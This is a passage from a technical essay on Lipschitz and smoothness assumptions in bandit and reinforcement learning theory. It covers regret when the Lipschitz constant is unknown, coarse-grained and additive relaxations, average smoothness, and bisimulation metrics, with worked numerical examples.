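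The best L also depends on how long the agent will act. Exploring with a large L reduces reward at first, but the agent can use what it learns in every later episode. The experiment lasts only 50 episodes, which leaves little time to make up the lost reward, so the best L may be smaller than it would be over 50,000 episodes.

### The price of not knowing L

The loss from not knowing the Lipschitz constant is easiest to calculate in a bandit problem, where the agent faces the same choice in every round and its actions do not affect later rounds. Suppose each action is a number from 0 to 1, rewards are noisy and lie between 0 and 1, and the average reward, as a function of the action, has Lipschitz constant L, which is at least 1. Regret is the total expected reward lost over T rounds compared with always taking the best action.

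If L is known, a simple method is to divide the interval into m equal parts and treat each part as one action. The best part is at most L/m worse than the best action, which costs up to TL/m in total. Learning which part is best costs about √(Tm). The two costs are equal when m is L^(2/3) · T^(1/3), and the regret is then of order

T^(2/3) · L^(1/3)

No method has regret of a lower order in the worst case. An engineer who guesses that L is 1 uses only T^(1/3) parts, and the first term of the regret becomes T^(2/3) · L. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that needs no guess. It runs several copies of a learning algorithm, each tuned to a different smoothness, and shifts trials towards the copies that do well. Its regret is of order T^(2/3) · L^(1/2). The table ignores constants and logarithms.

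| Method | Order of regret | Factor for L = 100 | Regret for L = 100, a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L known | T^(2/3) · L^(1/3) | 4.6 | 46,000 |
| Adaptive | T^(2/3) · L^(1/2) | 10 | 100,000 |
| Guess that L is 1 | T^(2/3) · L | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The last entry equals the number of rounds, so the guarantee is trivial. Overestimating L does much less harm in one dimension. If the engineer sets L to 100 when it is really 1, the regret is only 4.6 times as high as with the correct value.

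The gap between the first two rows is unavoidable. Suppose a familiar action pays Δ more than all the others, except that a narrow peak somewhere may pay Δ more still. The interval has room for about L/Δ such peaks. An algorithm that is to lose at most B when there is no peak can afford B/Δ trials away from the familiar action, so at least one possible location gets no more than B/L of them. Detecting a difference of Δ through the noise takes about 1/Δ² trials. If Δ is √(L/B), the algorithm can therefore miss the peak, which costs it

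T · Δ = T · √(L/B)

An algorithm that does as well as possible when L is 1 has B = T^(2/3), and the loss is then T^(2/3) · L^(1/2). With a million rounds and L = 100, Δ is 0.1 and there are about 1,000 possible locations. Each location gets about 100 trials, which is just at the limit of detection.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the adaptive method can instead keep the factor L^(1/3) if the power of T rises from 2/3 to 3/4. In the example, that gives a regret of about 147,000 instead of 100,000. They prove that no algorithm can improve on either combination for every L.

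### Estimating L in a first phase

*Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* by Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu achieves the same order of regret as with L known. This is consistent with the result above because the paper also assumes a limit M on the second derivatives, which, as explained earlier, rules out narrow tents. The agent first divides the space into a grid with m cells along each edge, samples every cell equally often and averages the rewards in each. It estimates L as m times the largest difference between neighbouring averages, plus a margin for noise. It then uses this estimate to choose the number of cells in a new grid and runs a standard bandit algorithm on them.

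Without noise, the estimate lies between L − 7M/m and L. The agent doesn't need to know M to run the method, but M determines when the guarantee takes effect. In one dimension, with the paper's most favourable example settings, this takes about

(8M/L + 1)^4.87

rounds. For M = 1,000 and L = 100, that is about two billion. An engineer who does not know M can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

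*Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (2026) uses the same kind of grid estimate for several agents that interfere with one another when they choose the same action.

### Unknown exponents

The agent may not even know whether the function is Lipschitz or only Hölder continuous with some exponent α. *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji, 2019) assumes the Hölder condition only between the best action and each other action. If L and α are known, the regret grows as T^((α+1)/(2α+1)). If neither is known, one of the best achievable rates is T^((α+2)/(2α+2)), up to logarithms. For a Lipschitz function, the exponent of T rises from 2/3 to 3/4, which over a million rounds raises the regret from about 10,000 to 32,000. For α = ½, the exponent rises from 3/4 to 5/6 and the regret from about 32,000 to 100,000.

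The reason, as with an unknown L, is that an algorithm that performs very well on smooth functions explores too little to find a narrow peak on a rough one. Tuning the algorithm to reach the ideal power of 2/3 for Lipschitz functions makes the power for α = ½ at least 7/9, instead of the ideal 3/4.

Hadiji achieves these rates by starting with a fine grid and making it coarser. Each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and has half as many cells, which limits the reward lost to exploration. The agent can also replay a random action from an earlier stage, which on average earns as much reward as that stage did, so it can still benefit from a good region it found before the grid became coarser.

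The penalty arises because every poor action along the way counts against the agent. If only the quality of its final choice matters, the agent can explore freely. Hadiji notes that not knowing the exponent then worsens the result by at most logarithmic factors, as do Liu, Wang and Singh (2020) in *Smooth Bandit Optimization*. Training in a simulator is closer to this case than learning on a robot that can break.

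Gur, Momeni and Wager (2021), in *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits*, found a similar loss in performance in problems where the agent sees some information before each choice. For example, a film service may use a viewer's tastes to choose between two images advertising a film. The exponent describes how smoothly each image's success rate changes with those tastes. In one of their examples, an algorithm that knows the exponent has regret of order T^0.5, while one that is optimal for a smoother class has regret of at least order T^0.618 in the worst case. If the engineer assumes too high an exponent, a standard algorithm can have linear regret.

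They also give a condition, called self-similarity, that removes this cost up to logarithmic factors. If we divide the space into cells of width h and approximate each payoff function in each cell by a polynomial (a constant when the Hölder exponent β is at most 1), Hölder continuity limits the largest error to a multiple of h^β. Self-similarity requires the largest error to be at least b · h^β for some fixed b > 0 at every sufficiently small scale. The agent can then infer β by comparing the errors at different scales. For example, β is 1 if halving the cell width halves the error, and ½ if it reduces the error only by a factor of about 1.41.

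The value function of the circle example, V(s) = cos(2πs) + γV(2s), is one such function. Its fine irregularities are copies of the coarse ones at half the width and γ times the height, so measurements at coarse scales show how rough the function is at finer ones.

Self-similarity only makes the exponent learnable; Gur and colleagues prove that it does not make the problem easier for an agent that already knows the exponent. No finite sample can confirm the condition, since it covers scales finer than any data. It also constrains L little, because a function that is flat except for a narrow tent-shaped peak satisfies it with exponent 1, however steep the peak's sides are.

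### From one choice to many steps

The lower bounds carry over to reinforcement learning, because a bandit problem is a reinforcement learning task with one-step episodes. An exploration algorithm that has to handle every Lipschitz task therefore cannot avoid the loss in performance that comes from not knowing L.

The bandit methods are harder to apply to reinforcement learning. In a bandit problem, the agent loses a known amount in each cell and can add up these losses. Touati and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, errors also spread from later steps to earlier ones through the training targets. An L that is too small at the last step can therefore lower the ceilings at every earlier step. The adaptive guarantees of Krishnamurthy, Hadiji, Gur, Liu and their colleagues do not cover this effect because they all concern bandits.

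A first phase of uniform sampling is also often impossible, because the agent cannot choose its state directly. Suppose the swimmer tries to sample the whole river with random strokes between −0.1 and 0.1. The current carries it left by an average of 0.05 per step, and it gets from position 0 to 0.9 in fewer than one episode in 10¹⁶. The largest jumps of V are beyond 0.9. Optimistic exploration would take the swimmer there much sooner, but it requires a value for L from the start.

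## Weaker conditions and other ways to measure distance

The Lipschitz condition fails if a single pair of states violates it, however close together they are. One alternative is to tolerate some violations. Another is to change the metric so that states with different values are far apart.

### Ignoring pairs that are close together

Gottesman and colleagues leave out all pairs closer than some distance α. Their coarse-grained constant, written here for V, is

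L_α = sup |V(s) − V(s′)| / d(s, s′), over pairs with d(s, s′) ≥ α

As α shrinks to zero, L_α rises to L*. If the values span a range R, L_α is at most R/α, so it is finite for every bounded function, including those with jumps. L_α is useful only when it is well below R/α, because a constant of R/α allows a change of R at a distance of α, and no two values differ by more than R anyway.

In the river example, V falls by 0.1 at position 0.95 and by another 0.09 at 0.90, so two swimmers just over 0.05 apart can differ in value by 0.19. With α = 0.05, L_α is therefore 3.8, well below R/α, which is 20.

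If a known state s′ is at least α away from s, V(s) differs from V(s′) by at most L_α · d. For closer states the definition gives no direct limit, so Gottesman and colleagues go through a third state z. On a line, z can lie beyond s, at a distance of α from s and d + α from s′. Adding the permitted changes from s′ to z and from z to s gives

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L_α · (d + 2α)

This limit does not shrink to zero as s approaches s′, because V may jump between them. Even with unlimited data, the gap between the upper and lower limits can reach 2αL_α, since the tightest limits come from states about α away. The table shows the trade-off for the river example, where values lie between 0 and 1.

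| α | L_α | Gap that can remain with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A large α gives tighter limits far from the data and looser ones nearby. An engineer who knows L_α for several values of α can compute all the limits and keep the tightest. Gottesman and colleagues do this with five values on a staircase function and get much tighter limits, but concede that knowing so many constants takes a lot of domain knowledge.

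They also plotted coarse and ordinary Lipschitz bounds from 1, 5 and 50 exact observations of two test functions. One was a sine wave on a slope, 3 sin(4πx) + 5x, whose Lipschitz constant is about 43. With α equal to one wavelength, L_α is about 13, and the coarse bounds were tighter than the ordinary ones except near the observations. The other was a staircase with steps 0.1 high and 0.1 wide. Its Lipschitz constant is infinite, so ordinary bounds don't exist, but L_α is 2 for α = 0.1. Both functions have known formulas, so these comparisons don't test how hard it is to find L_α for an unknown function.

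The coarse bound's advantage grows with dimension. When L_α is at most a third of L*, the coarse bound is tighter at every state farther than 2αL_α/(L* − L_α) from the data. If L* is 100 and L_α is 10 for α = 0.1, that distance is about 0.022. With a million data points in a six-dimensional unit cube, more than 99% of the volume is farther than that from every data point under the maximum metric.

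Gottesman and colleagues prove a more modest result for learning. If L_α is at most half of L, using coarse bounds in the exploration algorithm ZoomRL lowers its regret for at least the first 2/(3α) episodes. That is 13 episodes for α = 0.05 and about 670 for α = 0.001. Later, when data are dense, the ordinary bounds are tighter, if a finite L exists and the engineer knows it.

### What reachability adds

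Samples alone can't give an upper bound on L_α either. A spike of height h makes L_α at least h/α, however narrow it is. The tent of height 0.1 from the section on finite data gives an L_α of 2 for α = 0.05, but a sample that misses it contains only zeros. Gottesman and colleagues therefore also assume a limit on how much V can change between neighbouring states. With this limit, sampling at a density above about 1/α is enough for an upper bound.

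Suppose V changes by at most J between any two states up to d₀ apart, and every state lies within d₀ of a data point. Any two states at least α apart then have data points nearby whose values differ from theirs by at most J each. This gives

L_α ≤ max over i, j of ( |V(sᵢ) − V(sⱼ)| + 2J ) / max( α, d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − 2d₀ )

where the pairs of data points are at least α − 2d₀ apart. In the river, J is 0.1 for d₀ = 0.05. Twenty evenly spaced exact values then prove that L_α is at most 1.84 for α = 0.5, and the correct value is 1.37.

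The limit J comes from the reachability argument in the section on jumps, in which an agent in the worse of two states travels to the better one. It also gives a bound without any data. If the agent can travel between any two states up to d_min apart in k steps, a distance just above d_min takes two such trips, so for α = d_min

L_α ≤ 2J / d_min

In the river example, this bound is 4, close to the correct value of 3.8. For a robot with γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and d_min = 5 centimetres, the bound is 40 per metre if the trip takes one step and about 380 per metre if it takes ten.

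Gottesman and colleagues argue that such assumptions are easier to verify than smoothness of the Q-function because they concern the dynamics. An engineer often knows how far a machine can move in one step. This is convincing for a slow robot in an open room. But the assumption covers every pair of nearby states, and one undiscovered trap makes it false, so recorded trajectories cannot confirm it any more than they can confirm a Lipschitz constant.

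Momentum weakens the bound even in open space. A car driving at 10 metres per second can't get to the state five centimetres behind it, at the same speed, without braking, reversing and accelerating again. If that takes 400 steps and γ is 0.99, J is 98% of the largest possible difference in value, so the bound is practically useless.

The original assumption also requires that a failed attempt leaves the agent within d_min of its destination. A relaxed version lets a failure, which has probability p, carry the agent up to m times d_min farther away. The expected length of the trip then rises from k to

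k / (1 − p − mp)

steps. With p = 10% and m = 3, the limit on jumps in the river rises from 10% to 16% of the highest value. With m = 9 the denominator is zero, and the agent may never arrive.

### Allowing a fixed error

Touati and colleagues weaken the condition differently. They assume that Q* is the sum of a function with Lipschitz constant L and an error of at most ε, so that

|Q*(x) − Q*(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) + 2ε

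for any state-action pairs x and x′. Each cone keeps its slope, but its tip moves 2ε away from the known value. The river's V satisfies the same condition with L = 2 and ε = 0.05. If n jumps separate two positions, their values differ by at most 0.1n, and the positions are more than 0.05(n − 1) apart.

This additive condition is closely related to the coarse-grained one. On a line with enough room for the third state, a known L_α implies the additive condition with L = L_α and ε = αL_α. Conversely, the additive condition implies that L_α is at most L + 2ε/α. Gottesman and colleagues prefer their version because it specifies the scale below which changes are ignored, but ZoomRL runs under the additive condition without modification.

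However, the extra regret described in the previous section grows with every episode, so more data never removes it. The engineer also has to know both L and ε, instead of L alone. Exact data can show that a particular L and ε are too small together, but the function can still have a spike taller than 2ε between the samples.

### Local and average slopes

A single constant has to cover the steepest part of the function. A local constant describes one state:

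Λ(s) = sup over s′ of |V(s) − V(s′)| / d(s, s′)

L* is the largest of these local slopes, but the cone at a known state sᵢ only needs the slope Λ(sᵢ). In the round room, Λ is about 3.6 per metre at the charger, while L* is 5.70. The cone from the charger gives a lower bound on V at the wall of −14.4 with Λ, which is the true value, and −22.8 with L*. However, Λ(sᵢ) depends on the values at all other states, so it is no easier to bound from data than L*.

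*Functions with average smoothness* (Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich, 2020) averages the local slope over the data distribution. If inputs are uniformly random, the average is about 1.4 for the tent of slope 100 in the middle of the unit interval. Making the tent a hundred times narrower raises its steepest slope to 10,000 but the average only to 2.4.

If a function has a jump, the average of Λ is usually infinite, because Λ grows like one over the distance to the jump. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore also use a "weak mean", which is the largest value, over all t, of t times the probability that Λ is at least t. For a step of height 1 in the middle of the unit interval, the weak mean is 2.

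A function can be easier to learn if its average slope is small, even when its Lipschitz constant is large, because steep regions that rarely appear in the data hardly affect the average error. For a fixed accuracy, learning a function with Lipschitz constant L in d dimensions takes on the order of L^d samples, and Ashlagi and colleagues aim to replace L with the average slope. If L is 100 and the average slope is 10, that would reduce the number of samples in six dimensions from around 10¹² to around 10⁶. The guarantee they prove is much weaker, since the extra error on new inputs shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(8d)) with n samples. Halving that error in six dimensions takes about 280 trillion times as many samples.

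The result's assumptions are also easier to check than a Lipschitz condition, because none of them concern the target. The learner chooses a function that fits the sample and has a limited average slope. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the function's average slope and error on new inputs from the same distribution are not much larger than on the sample.

A policy that maximises over actions does not draw its inputs from that distribution. If all actions are worth 0 and the critic wrongly predicts the same tent, a policy that picks the highest prediction always chooses the tip, where the error is a thousand times the average. Near the tip, the average slope is 100 instead of 1.4. Average smoothness is therefore better suited to evaluating a fixed policy on the states it already visits.

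### A metric that makes every Q-function Lipschitz

Changing the metric can make the Lipschitz condition true automatically. The simplest example is the 0–1 metric, which puts any two different state-action pairs at distance 1. Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, use it to study several agents that learn together from a fixed dataset. With rewards between −1 and 1, Q-values lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so every Q-function has a Lipschitz constant of at most

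2 / (1 − γ)

The constant holds without any assumption about the dynamics. But for γ = 0.99 it is 200, the full width of the range from −100 to 100, so knowing one value does not narrow the others any further than that range does.

Under the 0–1 metric, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance. Jin and Montana use this to bound the error in a policy's estimated value. Besides two terms for other errors, their bound contains

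4γ / (1 − γ)² · Σ TVᵢ

where TVᵢ is the total variation distance between agent i's new policy and its recorded behaviour. The sum grows linearly with the number of agents who change their behaviour, which supports the paper's method of changing only some agents' actions at a time. But for γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 39,600. If predictions stay between −100 and 100, no error can exceed 200, so the bound is informative only when the distances add up to less than about 0.005.

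The theorem also requires the learned Q-function to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/(1 − γ). Jin and Montana suggest encouraging this with spectral normalisation or gradient clipping. But under the 0–1 metric, the requirement limits only the range of the predicted Q-values, so clipping those values to between −100 and 100 is enough.

Touati and colleagues consider a similar metric for finite tasks with episodes of H steps, in which the distance between any two different state-action pairs is H. This gives Q* a Lipschitz constant of 1. ZoomRL's regret then grows as √(N · H⁵ · K), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of pairs and K the number of episodes. An algorithm that keeps a separate table entry for each pair has the same guarantee. Under this metric, the agent has to learn about every pair separately, and N is infinite when states are continuous.

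Text causes a similar problem. Suppose a state is a written status report, and the distance between two reports is the number of words that differ. "The valve is open" and "the valve is closed" are at distance 1, the smallest possible for different reports, but one may be worth far more than the other. If changing a single word can change the value by its full range, the Lipschitz constant equals that range, and the bound is as uninformative as under the 0–1 metric. An embedding, which turns each text into a vector, allows finer distances. But an embedding trained on word use may place "open" and "closed" near each other because they occur in similar sentences.

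### Measuring distance by rewards and transitions

A more useful metric would put two states close together only if they lead to similar rewards. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) points out that this exact equivalence is unstable, since tiny changes in the rewards or probabilities can produce completely different groups.

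Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replace the equivalence with a distance. In a common form, it is

d(s, s′) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W_d(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

where W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions, measured with d itself. The definition is circular, but one can solve it by starting with d = 0 everywhere and repeatedly computing the right-hand side. As *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains, each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, so the process converges to a single solution, the bisimulation metric. Bisimilar states are at distance 0.

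The optimal value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under this metric. Suppose an estimate of V differs by at most d(s, s′) between any two states. After one Bellman update, the values of the same action at s and s′ differ by at most the reward difference plus γW_d, which is again at most d(s, s′). Starting from an estimate of zero and repeating the update gives

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

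There is no condition on γL_P. Ferns and colleagues suggest multiplying the reward term by 1 − γ, which keeps all distances at or below 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The Lipschitz constant is then 1/(1 − γ), as in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021). *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the idea to states from two different decision processes.

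Under this metric, two images from a robot's camera that differ only in the colour of the wallpaper are at distance 0 if the colour affects neither rewards nor movement. The metric can also assign a large distance to two points on opposite sides of a thin wall. These are advantages over distance in pixels or metres.

Bisimulation distances can nevertheless be far larger than differences in value. In the round room, if two robots stand still x metres apart on the same radius, their rewards differ by x at every step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted differences add up to 10x. The bisimulation bound is therefore 10 per metre, the same as the formula L_r / (1 − γL_P) gives, although V never changes by more than 5.70 per metre.

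The problem is worse in the river example. Swimmers at 0.96 and 0.97 can both finish in one step, so both positions are worth 1. But a stroke of 0.085 takes the swimmer at 0.97 to the goal and leaves the other at 0.995. Their rewards differ by 1 on this step and by 1 on the next, so the distance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, however close together they start. The distance is this large because the maximum in the definition covers every action, including strokes the best policy would never use. With a distance of 1.9, knowing V at one position gives no information about V at the other.

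For a fixed policy, there is no maximum over actions. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) studies systems without actions and shows that the bisimulation metric for them is an optimal-transport distance between Markov chains, with differences in reward as the cost. Under the river's best policy, 0.96 and 0.97 are at distance 0, as one would want. But 0.95 and 0.9499 are still 1.9 apart, although their values differ by only 0.1. One swimmer collects the reward a step earlier than the other, so their rewards differ at two steps, and the metric adds these differences instead of letting them cancel. The distances also change whenever the policy does.

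### Computing and learning the metric

Each round of the calculation by Ferns and colleagues solves a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is about two million problems per round. If distances lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes 459 rounds. The bound on values divides the distance by 1 − γ, so an error of 0.01 in the distance becomes an error of 1 in the bound.

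A faster method treats the calculation as a game over pairs of states. One player chooses actions to maximize the distance, and the other chooses how to move probability so as to minimize it. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows that this game is a robust Markov decision process, in which an agent plans for the worst transition probabilities in a given set. Algorithms for robust Markov decision processes can therefore compute the metric. One of them, robust policy iteration, takes polynomial time when γ is fixed and was more efficient than the standard iteration in the paper's experiments.

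These methods all require the rewards and transition probabilities of every state. Anyone who has those can compute V* directly with much less work. Ferns and colleagues instead wanted to merge similar states into a smaller problem and bound the resulting error in value.

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to learn the metric from data. *Block Contextual MDPs* describes earlier work that used bisimulation to learn a representation. A typical method trains an encoder so that the distance between two vectors matches the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the predicted next states. The second term contains the encoder's own distances, so errors accumulate as they do with bootstrapped values. If each training target is wrong by at most e, apart from the error in the next states' distances, the largest error D in the learned metric satisfies D ≤ e + γD, and hence

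D ≤ e / (1 − γ)

With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, D can be 1. Two states at a learned distance of 0 may then differ in value by 1, as in the additive condition with 2ε = 1.

Even e is unknown for rewards the agent has never seen. Before the swimmer first reaches either end of the river, all recorded rewards are 0. A learned metric that assigns distance 0 to every pair of positions then satisfies the equation exactly on all the data. Under that metric, V would have to be constant, so an agent relying on it would have no reason to swim towards the goal.
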